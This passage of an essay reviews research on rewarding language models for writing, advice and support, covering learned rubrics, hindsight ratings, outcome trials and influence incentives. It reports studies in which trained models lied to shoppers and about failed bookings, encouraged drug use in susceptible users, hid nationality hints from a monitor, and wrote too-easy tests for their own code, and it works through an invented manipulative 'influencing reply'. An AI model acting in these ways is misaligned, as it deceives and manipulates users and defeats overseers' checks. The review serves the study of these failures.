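That final gain is small. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had started at 65.3, and most of its improvement on this test came from an earlier stage in which it imitated 20,000 examples of reasoning. On a test of writing under particular constraints, the reward contributed more, raising the score from 42.0 to 49.8. A version the researchers trained with a rubric as the reward did worse on all four writing tests.

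Language models graded all of these writing tests. The researchers also defend perplexity by showing that its rankings correlate with those of large models at 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence for doing without a model judge therefore comes from model judges, and no human readers were involved in these comparisons. The method also copies the standards of whoever wrote the reference answers, good or bad.

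### Learning to recognise expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch*, published by researchers at Meta in October 2026, combines human writing with written criteria. The researchers removed a section from good scientific papers and had leading models write a replacement of similar length. When they simply asked Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 which version was better, the judges preferred the models' text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. A developer who used such a judge as the reward would train the model to write less like human experts.

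The researchers therefore trained the rubrics before they trained the writer. They assumed that the expert's text should score higher than the model's. One language model writes a rubric for each missing section, following general instructions, and another revises those instructions after examining cases where the model's text still scores higher. The revisions have to widen the gap by rewarding "genuine quality" and not superficial signs of authorship. After a few rounds, the average score on held-out papers had risen from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human text and fallen from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The new rubrics reward an author for selecting what matters and for not turning every section into a short version of the whole paper.

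The researchers then used the learned rubrics as the reward for a mid-sized Qwen model. They did the same for stories, using public-domain books by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners, and for Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good. GPT-5.6 graded the results with the learned rubrics on a scale where the human text scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
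|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of scientific papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The comparison with other models gives the trained model an advantage, because only it was trained on these kinds of rubrics. The researchers therefore also compared its texts from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and preferred the new ones by 16 to 2 for papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. These margins are large, but the tests were small. The researchers were also judging a method they had designed, and the main fault they found in the old papers, writing a miniature of the whole, is the one the learned rubrics penalise. They compared the new texts only with the model's earlier work, not with the experts' originals.

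With this method, it matters less who writes the criteria, but somebody still has to choose the experts. The method also keeps one advantage of written criteria, because people can read the rubrics and see what the model has learned to value.

### Resemblance and quality

All three rewards based on human text assume that writing is good if it resembles good human work or helps to predict it. But a poem can copy a great poet's style and still be dull, while an original poem may resemble nothing written before. If the reference text is about fishing trips, a funnier poem about the friend's terrible coffee won't make that text more probable, so it will receive little reward.

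Gurung and Lapata state this assumption openly and test it. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with people's choices, so it tracks readers' preferences somewhat but leaves most of them unexplained. Their reward offers some protection against cliché. The frozen model can already predict stock phrases without a plan, so a plan is rewarded mainly for helping to predict what is particular to the chapter. However, a plan gets no reward for leading to a better chapter than the one the author wrote.

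*Aligning Autoresearch* reports some evidence that its rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text. Well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the three gaps should be about equal. Even the poor papers scored higher than GPT-5.6, so either GPT-5.6 writes worse sections than weak scientists do, or the rubrics give some credit for sounding human.

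Other results show that a model can satisfy the rubrics without writing like the experts. After the first round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained with, higher than the human authors, but its score on the next set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. This is an example of over-optimisation, which a second round of training corrected. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and the rubric scores did not reflect this. When the researchers added a simple program that compared such statistics with the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

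The procedure is also meant to stop once the rubrics no longer show a gap between the model and the experts. The researchers hope for superhuman writing, but at that point the reward no longer pushes the model to improve. Readers' choices have no such limit, because a reader can prefer a new poem to every older one. But a developer must keep collecting those choices as the model's writing changes.

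For the retirement poem, learning from either readers or good poets would probably improve on a stock rhyme. Readers can tell when a poem is lively, and good poets show how to end one. But neither forum readers nor prize-winning poets know the friend, so the user would still have to choose among the drafts.

The café plan is harder to judge. Readers who compare two replies can say which is clearer or more convincing, but they haven't seen the user's accounts. A model can learn from an experienced adviser's letter to work out the rent before praising the plan, but the letter doesn't show whether the person who received it was still in business three years later.

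## The view that the reward should wait for later results

Under all three proposals so far, the developer rewards the café advice before the user has acted on it. On this view, that is the main reason such advice seems to lack an objective criterion. In three years the café will either be open or have closed, whatever anyone thought of the advice. Similarly, a distressed person will or won't feel better next month, and a research idea will work or fail when somebody tries it. The developer should therefore wait for the result before giving the reward.

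The case for waiting is strongest against ratings that users give immediately. A user who rates business advice right away is predicting how it will turn out, based partly on what the assistant has just told them. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making the user more hopeful, even if the business is no more likely to survive. A hindsight rating, which the user gives after the consequences are known or simulated, removes much of the incentive to do this. It also isn't paternalistic, because the user is still the judge.

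### Rating a purchase after seeing what arrived

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the argument in mathematical form. Let s_t be the state of the world t steps after the conversation, a_t what the user does then, and v(s_t, a_t) how good that moment is for the user. The advice is worth

U = Σ γᵗ v(s_t, a_t),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. With an immediate rating, the user estimates U from beliefs that the assistant has helped to form. With a hindsight rating, the outcomes come from a world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens after the user acts. The world model's forecast doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. It may be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort it.

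The researchers tested this with simulated shoppers, and also with restaurant and course recommendations. In the shopping version, training had four steps:

1. A simulated shopper needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see a table of prices and features that the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one product or none.
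3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature.
4. The shopper compares this service with another and picks the better one. Training then uses these choices like any other preferences.

The version with immediate feedback skips the third step. A large Llama model served as both the shopper and the world model, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

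The researchers could also calculate how well the shopper had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, a small Llama model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' true score was −0.71, which means they would have done better to leave without buying anything. The model had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 but the true score rose to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model served as the world model, so the forecasts didn't have to be very good.

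The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with assistants trained in the two ways.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True score | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have thought the two assistants were equally good. The benefit also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

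The shopping task, however, had an objective criterion, since a table lists whether a television has 8K resolution. The experiment shows that hindsight recovers this criterion when the user can't see it at first. No table lists whether the café will survive, so a world model would have to predict it, and the reward would then be a language model's forecast about the coffee trade. Liang and colleagues themselves expect that decisions with long-term, complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulation.

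They also prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as they cover a longer period. The largest possible error shrinks in proportion to γᴺ⁺¹, where N is the number of steps covered. For slow decisions, this can require a long wait. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99 (an invented value), a rating after a year covers about 12% of the total weight, and covering 90% takes about 19 years.

### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

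In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute followed real people instead of simulating them. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

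Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People weren't much more careful when more was at stake, and over 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety and related matters into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Rewarding an assistant for the user's mood at the end of the conversation would therefore have encouraged it to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies. A reward based on the follow-up wouldn't create that incentive, but it would be nearly the same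 for both kinds of conversation.

The trial makes it doubtful that a single conversation changes general well-being enough to provide a usable training signal. It doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so both kinds may have helped a little or not at all. Three weeks is also a short time in which to change a career.

Personalising the advice did make a difference later. Half of the people who sought advice had a chatbot that knew their personal details and their answers to earlier questions. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half did (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. Developers need this kind of comparison between two ways of answering the same sort of request. Detecting the difference took about two thousand people, though, and even the personalised advice did no better than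 conversations about hobbies.

It is much easier to measure whether people follow advice than whether it helps them, but compliance would make a poor reward. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them. A developer who rewarded compliance would train the assistant to be persuasive, and would reward it even for bad advice like that which led the café owner to resign.

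Advice from language models looks more favourable when it is judged immediately. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared it with the top-voted answers on Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness. GPT-4o, the model in the British trial, beat the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure. These rankings are compatible with the trial's results, since advice can be better than a forum's and still change little in people's lives. But an expert who calls advice effective after reading it is predicting its effect, just as the user does.

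### Emotional support over weeks

Medicine has long judged treatments by their later results, and some researchers have done the same with chatbots. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. The 210 adults in the trial had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Therabot prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

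The trial is weaker evidence than it seems because it compared Therabot with a waiting list. People using Therabot got daily attention and had reason to expect improvement, while people on the list had neither. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but a developer choosing a reward needs to know which of two replies helps more. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* also calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with another active treatment.

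Such comparisons need many people. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot designed for therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone, with about 62 people per group. By the usual rules of thumb, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and two competent chatbots probably differ by less.

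*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines trials of chatbots that use a common form of talking therapy. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with the control groups. Across eight studies with 1,161 participants, the effect on anxiety was 0.03 and could easily be zero. This kind of chatbot would therefore earn a good reward if the developer measured depression, but almost none for anxiety.

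*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a similar analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, finds that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations. The effect was most reliable for chatbots that choose from prewritten replies. For chatbots that generate their own text, such as ChatGPT and Claude, the effect may be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

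These trials concern treatment, and most people who seek comfort from an assistant aren't patients. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment closer to everyday use, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice or spoke to one with an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes.

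Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But nobody had assigned them to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. This correlation would dominate the data if a developer collected later outcomes from ordinary users without random assignment. Training might then penalise whatever style of reply lonely people receive.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

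Research ideas seem better suited to this view, because carrying out an idea produces evidence about that particular idea. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which experts rated ideas for language-processing research without knowing their source. The experts judged ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more novel than those from human researchers.

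For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within topics they knew. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the core method. Each spent about 100 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

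| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After execution the AI ideas ranked below the human ones, but that difference isn't significant when each idea counts once, so it is only safe to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early lead. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly within each group. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting afterwards. A model trained on the early ratings would have learned to produce ideas that sound promising.

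Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. The finding about the judges doesn't depend on the model in the same way. Experts with years of publications rated proposals in their own field and could not tell which would work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found something similar with much stronger models. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agent could not look up, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work.

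The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas had looked good because they closely resembled the directions the human researchers took. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

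Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an agent had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers plainly poor, and have published one so that others can check.

Waiting may not have been necessary here. The agents had sent their drafts to automatic reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews they received recommended acceptance. The automatic reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A fairly accurate judgment was therefore available as soon as there was a draft to read, though only after the agents had done the experiments.

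The later result also depends partly on judgment. Reviewers gave both the old and the new scores for the 43 ideas, although for the new scores they could look at experimental results. Reviewers of finished research disagree a good deal. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

### Luck, delay and the road not taken

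Even a clear result may be weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose that good advice raises a café's chance of surviving three years from 50% to 60% (invented figures). Half of the badly advised cafés will still survive, and 40% of the well-advised ones will close. A developer would need about 385 cafés with each kind of advice to detect the difference reliably. A single café's result is mostly luck, so a reward based on it would often be low even when the advice was good.

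Training also depends on comparing several answers to the same request. *Rubrics as Rewards* used 16 answers to each question, but the café owner can act on only one, and nobody can know what the other 15 would have led to. A randomised trial can show which policy is better on average by comparing groups, but not which reply was right for this user.

Later results can also have causes other than the assistant's answer. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, and any of these may explain a good result. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and others had neither kind of information. People's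 ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and of how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the group whose chatbot had no information about them, the researchers could easily have attributed the change to personalisation. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the effect of using one is hard to separate from the effect of answering the same survey five days in a row.

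Delay and cost limit how much of this evidence a developer can collect. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid for work and reviews, testing 43 ideas cost about $120,000, or nearly $3,000 per idea, excluding computing costs. Training needs scores for many thousands of answers. Models also change faster than results arrive. When Kirgis and colleagues published their findings, they were already planning to repeat the test with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

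Reinforcement learning tries bad answers as well as good ones, which raises an ethical problem when those answers affect real people. A developer can't responsibly wait to see how potentially harmful advice turns out. The British researchers filtered every reply in their trial and replaced those that might do harm. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

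To learn the result, the developer must also store a conversation about somebody's marriage or savings, link it to that person, and contact them later. Anthropic has said it would like to interview people after they receive guidance. Paid volunteers agree to this kind of follow-up, but ordinary users may not want it. If the developer instead relies on users who come back and mention what happened, the data will leave out people who stopped using the assistant because its advice failed.

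Finally, many of the later results are self-reports. A depression questionnaire is a better criterion than a thumbs-up, because people use it to rate their own mood rather than the assistant. But people who liked the chatbot, or who want to please the researchers, may still report that they feel better. In the British trial, participants who said they had followed the advice also reported larger gains in well-being, and this was just as true when the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants may have given both answers because they thought the researchers expected them.

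Simulation avoids most of these problems. A world model can play out all 16 answers in minutes, as often as needed to average out luck, and no real person loses a livelihood. But this works only if the model's forecasts are right, which only real results can establish. Si and colleagues propose a similar approach for research, in which a reward model predicts how an idea will fare once somebody carries it out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists this as an open problem. For now, the few real outcomes that developers can collect are probably more useful for checking such predictions than as a reward.

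### Requests with nothing to wait for

A large share of requests have no later result that could inform the reward. In the wide count of ChatGPT messages from mid-2025, editing, personal writing, fiction and role play made up about 20% of all messages. Most of these have no consequences that somebody could later observe. A bedtime story, for example, has served its purpose once the child falls asleep, although a job application may lead to an interview. How-to advice, health and self-care, creative ideation and personal reflection made up about another 20%, but many of these have consequences that somebody could in principle observe.

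For the retirement poem, it makes sense to ask the user again the morning after the party, when they know whether people laughed. Their second judgment is better informed than the first, but it is still a judgment, and waiting another year would add nothing to it. The same applies to comfort when the user wants company for one bad evening. Even if they feel no different from everyone else a month later, the evening may still have been easier.

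Some of the café advice belongs here as well. After three years, the accounts will show whether the business makes money, but not whether it was worth the lost weekends and the smaller pension. The user will have an opinion about that, but running a café may have changed what they want from a job, so they might have answered differently when they first asked for advice.

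## The view that optimisation over a conversation should be limited

Months of talking to an assistant could change what a user wants, which is a problem for any reward based on the user's approval. An assistant can earn more approval by giving better answers, but also by making the user easier to please or more dependent on it. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell these apart, and training reinforces both.

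An influence incentive is a gain in reward that a model can get by changing what the user wants, believes or approves of. It is a particular worry with a multi-turn reward, which covers one or more whole conversations, because changing someone and benefiting from the change both take time. Hindsight ratings don't necessarily help, because by then the assistant has had longer to influence the user. Some researchers therefore want to limit the optimisation. A developer could add up the reward over fewer turns, optimise it less strongly, or not train on tasks without an objective success criterion at all.

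### Three ways to open a conversation

Suppose the café user rates every reply from 0 to 1 in a conversation of three turns, and the assistant can begin in one of three ways. A generic answer lists the usual pros and cons of opening a café. A clarifying question asks how long the user's savings would last, which is mildly annoying but makes the later replies fit. An influencing reply tells the user that they have a rare instinct for business, that friends will only discourage them, and that they should bring every decision to the assistant. It doesn't answer much, but afterwards the user approves of nearly everything. (The ratings are invented.)

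| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Clarifying question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Influencing reply | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

Training that counts only the first turn favours the generic answer, which has the lowest total over all three turns. Counting all three makes the question worth asking, but it also rewards influence, so training then favours the influencing reply.

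The question doesn't score highest at any horizon in between. Over two turns it scores 1.2, the same as the generic answer, while the influencing reply scores 1.45. Giving later turns less weight doesn't put the question first either, because the influencing reply is rated higher at every turn. If each turn counts γ times as much as the one before, the generic answer scores highest when γ is below about 0.23, and the influencing reply does when γ is above that.

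The result depends on users not minding the influence. If they noticed it and their later ratings fell to 0.7, the influencing reply would total 1.9 and the question would score higher. But people are least likely to complain about influence that makes them content.

An outside criterion could also change the result. Suppose somebody could score the user's final plan without asking the user, and gave it 0.5 after the generic answer, 0.9 after the question and 0.2 after the influencing reply. The totals would then be 2.3, 3.0 and 2.6. The question beats the influencing reply whenever its extra score is more than 0.3 higher, because without that score it trails by 2.1 to 2.4.

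A program can provide part of such a score by checking the arithmetic on the rent, but an influencing reply can get the arithmetic right too. The user's own judgment is the only evidence of how much security to give up, or whether a reply was comforting, and the influencing reply has changed that judgment.

### Who wants which limit

Few researchers defend any of these limits for today's assistants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites two papers that argue for keeping systems myopic, so that training accounts for only the near future. One is by Krueger and colleagues (2020), and the other is by Carroll, Krueger and two others (2023). In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful about the idea.

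In 2015, Taylor proposed a form of weak optimisation called quantilization. The system picks at random from the better actions that a trusted model might take, instead of searching for the action with the highest score. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also weakens optimisation, but it isn't mainly meant to protect users from influence.

No one seems to defend outright the strictest limit, which would rule out direct training on requests where the user's judgment is the only measure. Verma comes closest, recommending imitation over reinforcement learning for tasks whose results can't be checked, but because any substitute for a check would be weak, not because the model might change the user.

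Several recent papers treat short horizons as the greater danger. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction favours instant gratification over long-term welfare. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, similarly argues that ratings of single replies reward agreement and validation, even when a person's well-being requires discomfort or disagreement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a middle position, in which a system would maximise its estimate of the user's well-being within limits on how far it may shift the user's preferences or beliefs.

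### When the person who judges can change

Carroll's 2024 paper explains why it is hard to choose the right objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a reward function, R_θ, that depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event may have different values depending on which version of the person is judging it.

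In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. With any horizon of three steps or more, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

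Counting only Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him one. Derek, in another example, wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

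| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influence pays off over a long enough horizon |
| The person at the end | Objections by earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in early preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them |
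| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| The person now, for the next step only | The system is less capable, and quick forms of influence remain |
| One version of the person that the developer trusts | The developer has to choose the version, and the system may still influence the person away from it |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

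The last objective is attractive because it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but in Bob's case it permits nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot has to change people to be useful, so its developer has to decide which changes are acceptable. The paper assumes that the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they would change. Real developers don't, which makes the choice harder.

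The paper also shows why shortening the horizon only partly works. If influence loses C in approval at first and then gains g per turn, it takes C/g turns to make up the loss, so a shorter horizon removes some influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. But clickbait gains clicks now and loses trust later, so a system that optimises one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommendations.

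### Simulated users who could be exploited

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. In each round, a small Llama model talked to simulated users and then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit or were wondering whether to try something harmful. Others asked political questions or wanted to book a trip through a tool that returned an error.

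Before optimisation, the model had behaved well in nearly all these situations. Within a few rounds of optimisation, it was encouraging drug use and telling simulated users that their failed bookings had gone through. The users approved because they couldn't see the booking error.

Most real people wouldn't reward an assistant for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to do so. Those users' background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. This behaviour is hard to find because a random sample of 50 conversations would contain about one with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model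 looked no different from the original.

Neither of the safeguards that the researchers tried was reliable:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, but the model did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- They had a model judge remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions, including one with a constitution, was best throughout. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the error. The model instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

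The experiment is often relevant to arguments about long horizons, but it didn't successfully test them. Its conversations had only one or two turns, except in trials with up to ten, where training was unstable and didn't make the model significantly more harmful than training on one or two turns did. If anything, the results count against short horizons as a remedy, since the model learned to exploit people over one or two turns. The models were also small and are now old, and no real users took part.

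### What later work found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most attempts to train models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. Training a model to be truthful can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

There is now some evidence from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to predict what real users would do after each reply, such as agree, gain an insight, write at length or come back within a few days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose between candidate replies in simulated conversations.

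Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted return visits by 95% as much as rewarding a mix of 26 signals. But when agreement and similar reactions were rewarded, users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding long messages made users dwell on their problems and raised every measure of distress. The mix avoided both problems, and the company reports that a chatbot trained on it kept more users in a live test. However, this evidence comes from the chatbot's own developer, and return visits don't measure recovery.

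The study also gives some support to weak optimisation. Choosing the best of several replies was fairly safe, but training the model to produce high-scoring replies sometimes wasn't. One training method scored well on predicted return visits even though its replies had become one filler word repeated. Another lengthened replies from 116 words to 253 without adding anything useful. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reward can be safe for selecting replies and still unsafe to optimise.

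Simulated conversations may exaggerate or hide influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to and become more so as the conversation continues, while real users are less sycophantic than the models and change only a little. But in real conversations, sycophancy from either side predicted slightly more sycophancy from the other in the next turn. This is a correlation, but it suggests that assistants and users affect each other within a conversation.

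### The case for looking ahead

The best evidence for multi-turn reward comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They object that training on single replies teaches models to answer at once, even when the request is too vague to answer well. Their method scores a reply m by what it leads to:

reward(m) = average of R* over simulated continuations of the conversation after m,

where R* is a score for the whole conversation. A language model plays the user for the next few turns, with a goal that the assistant can't see. R* has three parts, which are success at the task, a model judge's score for how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for making the user read and write too much.

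In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply provides a program immediately but makes several wrong assumptions, while another asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, but the question received a much higher multi-turn reward and led to a program that passed every test.

Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model in this way on writing, coding and mathematics. It performed 18.5% better on average than the same model prompted to ask questions, and a model judge rated it 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

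The average improvement in performance combines a 32% rise in mathematics, an 18% rise in coding and a rise of only 5% in writing, the task closest to a request without an objective criterion. Even in writing, part of the reward did not depend on the simulated user, because the researchers took 100 published articles as the goals and measured how similar each final document was to its article. They used known answers in mathematics and unit tests in coding. A model that merely made the simulated user easier to please would have earned little from this part of the reward.

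Wang and colleagues trained a model for emotional support using only the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward. The influencing reply in the café example could score very well under that reward. *CollabLLM* would at least compare the finished plan with a reference, but nobody has a reference for the plan that this particular user should end up with.

### Approving a step without watching what follows

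A developer can reward foresight without a multi-turn reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, train the model on one step at a time but add an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary training maximises the current reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximises

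r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must not see what the step actually leads to. The model then has no reason to prepare a trick that only pays off later, unless the overseer already thinks the preparation is a good idea.

In the café example, suppose the overseer gives 0.2 to the generic answer, 0.6 to the clarifying question and 0.1 to the influencing reply. Adding the first-turn ratings brings the totals to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, so the clarifying question scores highest. But if the overseer mistakes the influencing reply for healthy encouragement and gives it 0.5, that reply scores highest, with a total of 1.0.

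MONA worked in three artificial experiments. In one, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor didn't notice. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without that information. In another experiment, where a model wrote both a program and the tests for it, ordinary training produced tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. The researchers could detect cheating because all three experiments had a right answer, which tasks such as comforting someone or writing a poem lack.

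Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on simulated outcomes. In the loan task, they let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval, and the hidden hints came back. *CollabLLM* may be open to the same problem, since its reward also depends on simulated continuations. Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection to the hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues.

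MONA can't prevent faults that are rewarded immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. It also doesn't settle whose judgment should count. If the user gives the approval, the model can still get it with a persuasive explanation. If the developer gives it, a third party is deciding what is good for the user, as with a constitution.

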